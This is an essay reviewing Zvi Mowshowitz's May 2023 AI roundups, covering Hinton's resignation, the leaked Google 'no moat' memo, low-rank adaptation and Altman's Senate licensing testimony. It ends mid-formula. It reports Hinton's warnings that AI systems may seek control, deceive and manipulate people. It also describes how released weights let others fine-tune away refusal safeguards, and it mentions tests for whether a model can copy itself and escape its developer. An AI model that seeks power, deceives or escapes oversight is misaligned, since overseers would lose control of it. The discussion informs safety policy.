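# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups of May 2023: Hinton's resignation, the "no moat" memo, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement

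## The weekly posts and Hinton's departure from Google

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes a long weekly post on developments in artificial intelligence on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He came to the subject from outside the field, having been a trader and a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, and he wrote similar weekly posts about Covid-19 during the pandemic. The AI posts also appear on LessWrong, a forum whose members were debating the dangers of advanced AI long before most newspapers were. Five of them, AI #10 to AI #14, cover the weeks from early May to 1 June 2023. During those weeks, discussion of extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI kills all humans, spread from specialist forums to the Senate and the front pages. Mowshowitz often writes "existential risk" instead, which also covers futures where people survive but permanently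 lose control over what happens. He is worried about these risks himself, and explained in AI #10 that no single route to catastrophe seemed overwhelmingly likely to him, but that he could see many plausible ways to lose and no good way to win.

Mowshowitz's weekly posts follow a fairly fixed order under recurring headings. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" comes near the top, mundane utility being his term for the practical usefulness of present AI tools, as opposed to their long-run effects. Sections on image generation, deepfakes, jobs ("They Took Our Jobs") and regulation follow, and towards the end he quotes people who are worried about AI killing everyone and people who are not. Under each heading he links or quotes a tweet, an article or a paper and gives his verdict in anything from one sentence to several paragraphs. In *AI #11*, for example, he passed on a claim that a language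 model reading news headlines could earn a 500 percent return on stocks. He said he didn't believe it, and that even a real advantage would fade once other traders copied it. Some large events get their own post. When the Future of Life Institute published its March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, he answered it separately and told readers of *AI #5* that the weekly post was for the "tons of other stuff".

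In AI #14, Mowshowitz takes one sentence to cover a correction to GPT-4's bar exam ranking. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4, then its strongest model, scored at about the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. A re-evaluation put the same answers at the 63rd to 68th, because the original comparison relied heavily on repeat takers who keep failing the exam. Mowshowitz prefers to compare GPT-4 with people who pass. It stood at the 48th percentile among them, so he concludes that it passes and is "an average lawyer". On his reading, the correction matters much less than the fall from 90 suggests. But the ranking doesn't show that GPT-4 is an average lawyer, since a lawyer's work includes a good deal that the exam doesn't test. His next item concerns an attorney who had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented and who, when the judge demanded to see those cases, submitted ChatGPT's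 text of them.

The five posts came out on consecutive Thursdays.

| Post | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI #10: Code Interpreter and Geoff Hinton | 4 May 2023 | A new ChatGPT mode; Hinton's resignation from Google |
| AI #11: In Search of a Moat | 11 May 2023 | A leaked Google memo on competition from open models |
| AI #12: The Quest for Sane Regulations | 18 May 2023 | Sam Altman's testimony to the Senate |
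| AI #13: Potential Algorithmic Improvements | 25 May 2023 | Research on getting more out of language models |
| AI #14: A Very Good Sentence | 1 June 2023 | The one-sentence statement on extinction risk |

### Code Interpreter

Mowshowitz opened AI #10 with two pieces of news. The first was Code Interpreter, a mode of ChatGPT in which, as the programmer Simon Willison describes it, the model writes Python code and runs it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Language models are unreliable at arithmetic on their own, but with the new mode a user could upload a data file and ask a question in English, and the model would write a program to compute the answer and report the result. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor with early access, uploaded a 60-megabyte file of census data and had the model analyse it and write an academic paper on what it found. The model produced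 the paper in seconds, and Mollick thought it was solid but unspectacular.

Mowshowitz found this "awesome" and suggested that "data interpreter" would have been a better name. It appealed to him because it could speed up a kind of work he would have liked to do more of. But he did not yet have access, and he wrote that it was very hard to know how much it mattered without trying it. Most users had to wait until July, when Willison (2023) discussed it as newly released.

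### The resignation

The other news was that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist born in 1947, spent decades working on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Most of his colleagues at the time thought the approach was a dead end, but it became the basis of modern AI. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and headline writers call him the "Godfather of AI".

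Hinton announced his departure in an interview with Cade Metz of the New York Times, published on 1 May 2023. *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a discussion post on LessWrong, reproduces the central passages. Hinton had quit after more than a decade at the company so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and he said a part of him now regretted his life's work. He told Metz that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." One commenter on the post replied that Hinton is among the few people who cannot use that excuse. The objection has some merit, given how few researchers persisted with neural networks when he did, although nobody can know how much longer the field would have taken without him.

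Hinton told the Times he feared that false photos, videos and text would leave ordinary people unable to know "what is true anymore", according to Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*. He worried that automation that began with drudge work might go on to take over much more. His longer-term fears were that people would let AI systems run code the systems had written, and that machines smarter than their makers might act on their own. He also thought competition was making companies less cautious. In his view, Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the year before, but Microsoft had since added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google was now hurrying to match it.

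On the day the interview appeared, Hinton denied on Twitter that he had left Google to criticise it. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly." This is compatible with the sentence about speaking freely, but Hinton objected to the framing, in which Metz introduced him as joining critics who accuse the companies of racing toward danger. Mowshowitz sided with Hinton, somewhat heatedly, and accused Metz of habitually implying untrue things to make his targets look bad. A week later Hinton complained about a headline from the Canadian broadcaster CBC that combined his warning with a journalist's remark about the money to be made.

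In a conversation with Will Knight of WIRED, which Mowshowitz excerpted in AI #11, Hinton said he had expected AI to become more capable than its creators in 30 to 50 years and now thought five to 20 more likely. He gave two reasons. Some months earlier he had invented a joke and asked PaLM, a Google language model, to explain it, and the model had explained clearly why it was funny. For years he had treated this as a test that machines would not pass for a long time. The other reason was that PaLM, though a large program, is far simpler than a brain. He had believed that software would have to approach the brain's complexity before it became much more capable, and he now thought this was probably wrong. The second reason is stronger, because a single success on a joke he could no longer recall is weak evidence. The joke makes a better story, though, and Fortune (2024) was still retelling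 it when he won the Nobel Prize.

### Why digital minds might learn faster

Hinton set out the argument behind that point at greater length in a lecture in Cambridge, and Mowshowitz quoted notes on the lecture in AI #14. For many years Hinton had wanted neural networks to imitate the brain because he thought the brain learned better. Large language models changed his mind, mainly because of how digital systems share what they learn.

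Everything a neural network has learned sits in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Because the weights are only numbers, an engineer can load the same ones onto many machines and get copies that behave identically. Suppose there are *n* such copies with weights *w*, and each reads a different batch of text. Copy *i* works out a gradient, *gᵢ*, which is a list with one entry per weight showing how the copy's error would change if that weight changed. The copies then average their lists, and every one of them makes the same adjustment:

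*w* ← *w* − η (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *gₙ*) / *n*

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After the step, the copies are identical again, and each has learned something from all *n* batches although it processed only one. With ten thousand copies, each benefits from ten thousand times the experience it could have had alone.

People cannot do this, because no two brains are wired the same way and a connection strength copied from one would mean nothing in another. A teacher has to put what she knows into sentences, and the pupil has to alter his own connections until he can produce something similar. A sentence of a hundred letters carries roughly a hundred bits of information, on the usual estimate of about one bit per letter of English. A network with a trillion weights that shares one 16-bit number for each weight sends 16 trillion bits in a single exchange. Much of that is redundant,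 so the raw ratio overstates the network's advantage, but the gap is still enormous.

Hinton said on the television programme 60 Minutes that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest chatbots of 2023 had about one trillion (Fortune, 2023). He suggested that the chatbots nevertheless hold far more knowledge. If so, they store more knowledge per connection, and Hinton suspects that back-propagation, the procedure that computes the gradients, may be a more efficient learning method than anything in biology.

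This last inference is the shakiest part. A weight in a program is a different kind of thing from a synapse in a brain, and much of the brain's wiring serves sight, movement and running the body. Language models are also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so people still learn more from each example. Hinton would presumably reply that a model doesn't need to learn as much from each example when thousands of copies can share what they learn. The sharing he describes happens during training. The chatbots of 2023 did not pool what millions of users told them during conversations, because their weights stayed fixed until the company trained them again.

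A system could know more than all of humanity and want nothing, so Hinton needs two more steps to get from ability to a risk of extinction. The first is an observation he made on CNN in the week he resigned, that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing keeping control of a more intelligent one. The second is that more control over its surroundings will help a system reach whatever goal it has, so a capable planner has a reason to seek control even if nobody asked it to. "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control", he told the New Yorker's Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, and he added that nobody knows how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting it. Writers on AI safety had been making this argument for years under the name of instrumental convergence. Hinton's own contribution is the claim about learning,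 which bears on how soon the problem arrives. Someone who accepts all of this can still hold that people will build systems without goals of the relevant kind, and much of the disagreement is about whether they will.

### What Mowshowitz and the critics made of it

Mowshowitz welcomed the resignation mainly for its honesty, because the Times had reported too little of Hinton's reasoning for him to judge it. "This is a big change", he wrote, and he praised Hinton for admitting an error about something so important. He understood why Hinton wanted to be free of a conflict of interest, but he would have liked such warnings to come from people still inside the companies. He was glad to note that Nando de Freitas, a research director at Google's DeepMind, shared Hinton's concerns. The news left him more hopeful, though less so than a man who had bet on doom against the economist Robin Hanson and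 paid a 10 percent penalty to get out of the bet after four days.

He also relayed the science writer Stuart Ritchie's observation that much of the coverage focused on misinformation and lost jobs and left out existential risk. Mat Smith's morning newsletter for Engadget did this, summing up Hinton's worries as jobs and misinformation. Hypebeast, a magazine mainly about streetwear, did mention the elimination of humanity but compared it to science fiction.

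Four weeks later, Mowshowitz addressed the argument about shared learning and admitted that it had not occurred to him. The day before AI #14, he had published a long list of the questions that forecasts of doom depend on, and it did not include Hinton's point. He explained that he had been concentrating on what would follow from advanced AI and much less on when it would come.

Some people objected to Hinton directly on Twitter. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos reminded him that most people in the field thought the idea of AI ending civilisation "baloney". Hinton answered that most people once thought the earth flat, and asked how Domingos planned to stop something much smarter than us from manipulating us into giving it control. Domingos replied that people less clever than Hinton manipulate him every day and he comes to no great harm. Mowshowitz thinks we should worry more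 if even mediocre manipulators succeed easily. He is right that their success offers no comfort by itself, but Domingos is partly right too, because people who are open to manipulation also live among rivals, laws and friends who limit what any one manipulator can get. Neither man argued whether those limits would hold against a much abler manipulator. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, proposed asking cognitive scientists, who know something about human intelligence, when machines would become smarter than people. Hinton wrote back, "I am a cognitive scientist", which established his credentials but didn't address her doubt about what "smarter" means.

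The economist Tyler Cowen said Hinton had not persuaded him. A critic in TribLIVE's report of the resignation objected that AI systems already do harm, and that the harm falls along existing lines of inequality. That is an argument about where attention should go, and it could be sound whether or not Hinton is right about the future.

Hinton's record as a forecaster gave the LessWrong commenters more solid evidence to discuss. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. One commenter thought he was mostly right about the technology, which by 2023 matched or beat the average radiologist on many tasks, but completely wrong about the consequences, since hospitals needed radiologists as much as ever. Both deadlines have now passed, and medicine still has radiologists. The error is relevant because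 Hinton is again reasoning from what a system can learn to what will happen in the world. But he hasn't always predicted change too early. In the same years he thought general machine intelligence was 30 to 50 years away, and he now believes that estimate was too long.

### Control, effort and care

Many headlines presented Hinton as calling for a halt to AI development, but he told WIRED that he had never said it should stop, that he did not think it could be stopped, and that AI could do wonderful things. He wanted equal effort to go into preventing the bad consequences. At Cambridge he likewise urged the people building AI systems to put comparable effort into improving them and keeping them under control. He also warned there that AI systems might adopt deception and the pursuit of power as steps toward other goals, and wondered whether humanity was "just a passing stage in the evolution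 of intelligence". He said that if superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, were five years away, the problem could not be left to philosophers and would need people with practical experience.

In AI #14, Mowshowitz defended Hinton's proposal to devote half of all effort to alignment, a demand many in the industry would call wildly unreasonable. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, and he argued that humans have always had the same problem with one another. Companies, families and societies devote a very large share of their resources to keeping their members honest and working toward roughly the same goals, and those that skimp on it tend to suffer. He added that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for months of safety checks and made it less useful in order to make it behave, and that without this work there would have been no product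 to sell. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks alignment only slows progress. It supports Hinton's proposal less than it seems to, because effort that makes a chatbot presentable to customers may do nothing to restrain a system cleverer than its supervisors. Mowshowitz acknowledged that such work might or might not help when it counted.

Hinton has maintained his warning since then. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, and in a February 2025 interview, Tech Stuff's *Denial Isn’t the Answer w/ Geoffrey Hinton* (2025), the hosts introduced him with his phrase about the "existential threat" from digital beings more intelligent than ourselves. He has changed his position on a halt, which he had earlier said was neither possible nor something he had asked for. In October 2025 he signed a statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on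 developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support.

Hinton's idea of AI safety has also changed. In 2023 he spoke of keeping AI under control. By the end of 2025, in an interview with Zhao (2025), he was proposing to give superintelligent systems "maternal instincts". He compared AI to a mother and people to her baby, a rare case in which the weaker party steers the stronger, because the mother cannot bear the crying and cares about the child. Hinton argued that a system that really cared about people would keep caring even if it could rewrite its own code, much as most mothers would refuse to have their instincts switched off although life would be easier without them. He expected the heads of technology companies to dislike the idea because they assume that humans must stay in charge.

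The proposal follows from his own premises. If less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, it makes sense to study the exception. But evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, through a process no laboratory can repeat, and the comparison gives no method for building anything like it into a network's weights. Developers would also have to do this before the system became too capable to correct.

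In June 2026 Fortune published a book extract by a journalist, Wright (2026), titled *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*. Wright admits in the title that he missed the power of Hinton's approach at the time, and he asks whether Hinton had seen it himself. Hinton said in 2023 that he had not foreseen how soon it would overtake people.

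## The leaked Google memo and the dispute over open models

On 4 May 2023, the day AI #10 came out, the technology newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document in which an employee warned that the company was losing its lead in AI to people who give their models away. Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* that an anonymous person had shared the text on a public Discord server, and that they had verified it but disagreed with it. Daniel (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* and reported that the memo had appeared inside Google in early April. Buffett's metaphor of a moat refers to a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's business.

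In *Leaked Google document*, the programmer Willison (2023) called the memo the most interesting thing he had read about language models in a while. Mowshowitz discussed it a week later in AI #11 and remarked that most people had by then moved on to other news.

### What Sernau argued

Sernau wrote that Google and OpenAI had been watching each other while "a third faction has been quietly eating our lunch". He meant the people working on open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. They got their start from LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights that Meta announced on 24 February. Meta published the code but held back the weights. Within a week someone had leaked them. Meta's licence ruled out commercial use, but that did little to stop individuals from experimenting, and new versions followed within days of one another. The following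 entries come from the timeline at the end of the memo.

| Date (2023) | Release | What was new | Training cost cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Stanford's Alpaca, with Eric Wang's alpaca-lora | LLaMA follows instructions; retraining takes hours on one consumer graphics card | None given |
| 18 March | Georgi Gerganov's compressed LLaMA | Runs at a practical speed on a MacBook | None given |
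| 19 March | Vicuna | A 13-billion-weight chatbot trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online | $300 |
| 25 March | GPT4All | A model, and a place to find others | $100 |
| 3 April | Berkeley's Koala | Human raters preferred it to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time | $100 |
| 15 April | Open Assistant | A public set of human feedback; its model won 48.3 percent of comparisons with ChatGPT | None given |

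Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Google's models were still slightly better, but he thought the gap was closing very fast, and he doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model when a free, unrestricted one was about as good. He also thought giant models were slowing Google down, because a company that trains a new one from scratch loses the improvements people have made to the old one, while someone with a small model can try another idea the next day.

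He advised Google to take small models seriously, work with outside developers and publish the weights of some of its smaller models, even though this meant giving up some control over how people used them. He thought secrecy was futile anyway, because Google's researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking what they knew with them. He pointed to Chrome and Android, open products through which Google had shaped whole industries. Meta was in that position in language models, he argued, because outsiders were building on LLaMA and Meta could put their improvements straight into its own products. This gave Meta "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

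### Low-rank adaptation

The low prices depend heavily on a cheap way to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which took 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them, a method they called low-rank adaptation.

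A language model stores most of its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Call one of them *W*. The method freezes *W* and replaces it in use with

*W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* a short, wide one. Suppose *W* has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. Give *B* 4096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* 8 rows and 4096 columns. Their product is again 4096 by 4096, so it can be added to *W*, but the two together hold only 2 × 4096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers. That is 256 times fewer to train. The price is that *BA* can only change *W* in a restricted way, because every column of the product is a mixture of the same eight columns of *B*. The number eight is the rank of the correction. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only a low-rank change, and in their tests the method did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.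 On GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough.

Training starts with *B* full of zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. After training, the user can add *BA* to *W* once, so the model runs no slower than the original. For GPT-3, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A correction this small is easy to share, and Sernau observed that since it contains none of Meta's weights, people could pass it around without regard to Meta's licence.

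But the correction is useless without *W*, which somebody has to pay for. Sernau answered that corrections accumulate. Many people can each add a low-rank change, and the sum need not be low-rank. The algebra is right, although in the example it would take at least 512 corrections of rank eight to reach the full rank of 4096. It doesn't follow that many cheap changes would together make a weak model into a strong one, and this is the memo's weakest point.

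### Mowshowitz on the moat

Mowshowitz wrote at the top of AI #11 that the arguments hadn't convinced him. He was relieved, because if Sernau was right "we live in a highly doomed world". His judgment about business and capability is separate from his judgment about danger, and a reader can accept either without the other. For example, an investor could agree that Google has no moat without finding that frightening.

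On the business question, Mowshowitz complained that the memo's argument was circular. Open developers had come fairly close to the leaders because Meta had given them a base model that was already fairly close. In reply, Sernau could have pointed to the models in his timeline that the chip company Cerebras trained from scratch in March. But these followed the design of GPT-3, which was nearly three years old, and he compared them only with other copies of GPT-3.

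Sernau had also reproduced a chart from Vicuna's makers, who used GPT-4 to grade chatbots, a method Sernau called "suspect". Google's Bard scored 93 percent and Vicuna about the same. Mowshowitz had a low opinion of Bard, so he concluded that a model as good as Bard wasn't ready for use, and that a test on which Bard gets 93 percent must be easy. If he was wrong about that, Bard was improving faster than the open models.

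Mowshowitz's answer to whether people would pay for a slightly better chatbot was "Hell yes". He was paying OpenAI $20 a month and would consider stopping only if a free model came very close to GPT-4 and had all the same features. He would also pay for an assistant built into his email and documents, even if an open model were equally good at the core task. But he is not a typical customer, because someone who writes about AI every week gets more out of a small improvement than most people do. He was less certain about customisation. Companies want models tuned to their own needs without handing over their data, and he expected a lot of demand for that.

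Sernau and Mowshowitz also disagreed about image generation. Sernau thought it had already shown what would happen to language models, because the open Stable Diffusion had quickly overtaken OpenAI's DALL-E in cultural impact. Mowshowitz had Stable Diffusion on his computer and liked it, but he considered Midjourney, a closed service, far ahead in quality. Both could be right, since Midjourney had stayed ahead by improving even though Stable Diffusion had overtaken DALL-E.

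Mowshowitz also asked what was stopping Google from using LoRA itself. Nothing was stopping it, and Sernau's complaint was that Google gave the technique too little attention. A published technique gives no one a lasting advantage, and closed companies can use everything the open developers publish while keeping their own work secret. Two weeks later, in *AI #13*, Mowshowitz largely agreed with the researcher Nathan Lambert, who had written that OpenAI and Google unfortunately do have moats, including their existing products and users. Mowshowitz added that he expected closed companies to have much better data.

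### Do cheap copies match the original?

Vicuna and Koala were trained on ChatGPT's answers. If a few hundred dollars of such training could reproduce ChatGPT, no company could keep a lead for long. Later in May, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), citing the memo as an example of it. Their team included all seven developers of Koala, which Sernau had cited as evidence.

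The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) of ChatGPT's output. Most of that output came from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as equal or better, which seemed to confirm the memo.

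The researchers then gave the models Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, no imitation | 20 |
| LLaMA 13B, trained on general ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| LLaMA 13B, trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

General imitation made the model worse, widening its gap to ChatGPT from 11 points to 16. Narrow imitation closed 7 of the 11 points, but only on the kind of question it targeted. The models had picked up ChatGPT's manner from the general conversations. Before training, LLaMA used a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81 percent. It also sounded authoritative nearly all the time. In one case it gave a confident, well-organised explanation of a machine-learning method that got everything wrong. Raters without expert knowledge easily miss such errors.

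Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from its original training, and that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. Their results give quantitative support to Mowshowitz's objection. But the largest model they tested had only 13 billion weights, and they used a simple training method and admitted that a more sophisticated one might transfer more. ChatGPT may also have seen some of the test questions in training, which would inflate its score. Their conclusion also leaves open developers an obvious way forward if someone builds and releases a better base model.

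### The danger of open release

A company that finds its chatbot helping people to make weapons can change it or switch it off, but once a model's weights are public, copies sit on machines all over the world and nobody can recall them. In AI #11 Mowshowitz quoted Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, making this point and adding that among a hundred thousand developers the least cautious will go fastest. That many people won't agree to slow down, as three companies might. Mowshowitz therefore regarded the need for very large training runs and the lead of a few laboratories as the last means of control, and Sernau was predicting that both would stop mattering.

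Releasing a model's weights also lets other people remove its safeguards. A chatbot refuses dangerous requests because its developers trained it to, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out, and low-rank adaptation lets them do it with little computing power. The week's new models in *AI #13* included a version of WizardLM with "Uncensored" in its name. In the imitation experiment, Gudibande and colleagues found that their models readily learned ChatGPT's habit of declining offensive requests. Fine-tuning that is too limited to add much knowledge can still teach a model to refuse, so it can presumably also teach a model to stop refusing.

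Mowshowitz blamed Meta because most of the models in the memo's timeline descended from LLaMA. He wrote that "Facebook destroys world" might be the most embarrassing way to go. Meta didn't choose to leak LLaMA's weights, but it later released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024 for anyone to download (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

Those who defend openness have good reasons. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the organisation's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. He writes that they didn't ask permission and couldn't have rented what they now own. Researchers benefit too. In *LLM Tuning & Dataset Perspectives*,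 Raschka thanked Meta for LLaMA as someone with no ties to a big technology company, and called it perhaps the most influential language model of 2023. Gudibande's team also needed LLaMA's weights to retrain it for the imitation experiment. Others worry that if only a handful of companies may have strong models, everyone else will depend on them. Critics of licensing soon objected that it would give those companies the moat they lacked.

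Mowshowitz granted that people who distrust concentrated power usually have sound instincts, but said that this time was different. He may be right about sufficiently capable models, because one malicious user could be enough to cause serious harm. That reasoning doesn't apply to a cassava detector, yet his plea in AI #11 to "stop open sourcing your AI models" made no exception for one. A limit based on capability would meet most of the objections on both sides. However, developers would have to judge a model's dangers correctly before release, including those created by what others might later add to it, because they couldn't undo a mistake.

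### Better methods for everyone

If large training runs are one of the last means of control, anything that gets more out of a small model weakens that control. Mowshowitz worried about this in *AI #13*, titled "Potential Algorithmic Improvements" after two new papers.

One of the papers introduced Tree of Thought. Language models do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning step by step, which is called chain of thought, but a model that makes an early mistake tends to continue from it. With Tree of Thought, the model proposes several next steps, judges how promising each one is, and can go back. The researchers tested the method on a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 6, 7 and 8, a model might begin with 7 + 8 = 15, after which no combination works. Tree of Thought lets it go back, try 8 − 7 = 1 and finish with 4 × 6 × 1 = 24. Mowshowitz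 called the gains on this puzzle dramatic.

In the other paper, researchers placed an agent in VirtualHome, a simulated household, where it carried out tasks and explored at random. They then fine-tuned language models on its experiences, using low-rank adaptation to save computing power and a second technique to preserve the models' existing abilities. They reported an average improvement of 64 percent on 18 tasks. Their small models, with 1.3 billion and 6 billion weights, matched or beat ChatGPT on some of them. Mowshowitz noted that he hadn't seen anyone else treat this as a big deal.

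Mowshowitz himself connected both papers with openness. If progress is all about algorithms and researchers mostly publish them, he wrote, "there's no stopping it". He meant published methods, which spread even when nobody releases any weights. This doesn't support Sernau's business argument, because Google can read the same papers, but it makes Mowshowitz's relief in AI #11 look less justified.

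### Open models in late 2026

Sernau expected open models to overtake closed ones, but by December 2026 they had not. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

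The gap hasn't steadily closed either. At release it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Mozilla, using a different measure, puts the lag at a little over four months. Companies may also have better models they haven't released, as Raschka points out, so their real lead is probably longer.

Sernau was wrong about how open models would keep up. Large companies with large budgets train the leading open models of 2026 from scratch, rather than making $100 improvements to a small model. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, about 85 times as many as Vicuna. Meta did not turn out to be the clear winner either. In Lambert's timeline, nearly all the important open releases between January 2025 and August 2026 are Chinese, and the exception is from OpenAI.

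People also kept paying for the best models. SemiAnalysis returned to the question in August 2026, when Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. But they judged that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do much of the work that earned Anthropic this money, and they reported fears that cheap open models would destroy the leading companies' profits. Sernau's warning about "comparable" free alternatives was premature in 2023 but is now a serious commercial question.

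Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported in November that the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, had used Chinese open models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Two Republican House committee chairmen were alarmed and warned that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions. In their report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee attribute the models' popularity to price, customisation and near-best performance, the same attractions Sernau listed.

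The chairmen also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. This is compatible with the imitation experiment, because Gudibande and colleagues found imitation weak where the base model was far behind its teacher, but expected it to work much better between models of similar strength. They also thought an imitator could not go far beyond its teacher. If the chairmen are right, this limit would help explain why open models keep following a few months behind.

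The claim about danger is harder to test. Three and a half years of open releases have not brought the catastrophe Mowshowitz feared, but he was worried about systems much more capable than LLaMA, so this is only weak evidence against him. Meanwhile, the lead he was counting on has proved short. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. A company that restricts a dangerous hacking skill in its closed model can therefore expect people to be able to download a model with a similar skill about half a year later.

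Large training runs are still necessary, as Mowshowitz hoped in 2023. But Chinese companies now do many of the training runs behind the best open models, and American licensing rules don't apply to them. According to Mozilla, politicians in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

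## Altman's Senate testimony and the proposals to regulate AI

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for AI licensing rules, which the United States did not have at the time. Under the system he wanted, developers would need the government's permission to build or release models above a set threshold, and the government could revoke it. He testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI.

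Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, began by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read in his voice. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows senators of both parties repeatedly bringing up social media, which they thought Congress had failed to regulate in time. Richard Durbin, chairman of the full committee, couldn't remember large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

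### Three plans

The witnesses stated their plans most clearly in reply to Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. He asked them to assume that many members of Congress don't understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone. He then asked for two or three rules in plain English.

Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". He would also write safety standards with specific tests that a model has to pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would then audit the model against these standards. In *AI #12*, Mowshowitz judged this the only crisp answer Kennedy got and the best in content, though he would have liked a stronger one.

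Montgomery defended what IBM calls precision regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Congress would define the high-risk uses, and companies would have to assess their systems for bias and other harms before using them for those purposes. People would also have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that this could work for a general tool, since the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud. Mowshowitz objected that IBM wanted no rules for training. IBM's rules would apply too late if a model could be dangerous before anyone used it.

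Marcus wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines. A developer would have to show outside scientists that the benefits exceed the harms before offering a system to 100 million people. He did not object to research, or to a first release to a million or ten million users, which might reveal problems while they were still small.

| | Altman | Montgomery | Marcus |
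|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | The computing power or abilities of a model | A high-risk use | Release to a very large public |
| Check before release | Licence, tests for dangerous abilities, outside audit | Impact assessment by the company | Safety case reviewed by scientists |
| Enforcement | A new agency that can withdraw licences | Mainly existing regulators | A new agency that can recall products |

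IBM's Montgomery told Lindsey Graham that she didn't think a new agency was needed, but when Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for one, she answered "absolutely". Blumenthal, who had spent his career in enforcement, was the most sceptical about agencies in general. He warned that Congress could create ten agencies, but the companies' scientists would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and expertise.

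### Where to draw the line

Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman to define what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he would prefer one based on what the model can do. His off-the-cuff examples were manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents.

Compute has the advantage that a regulator can estimate it in advance. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token of text, so with *N* weights and *D* tokens the total is about

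*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

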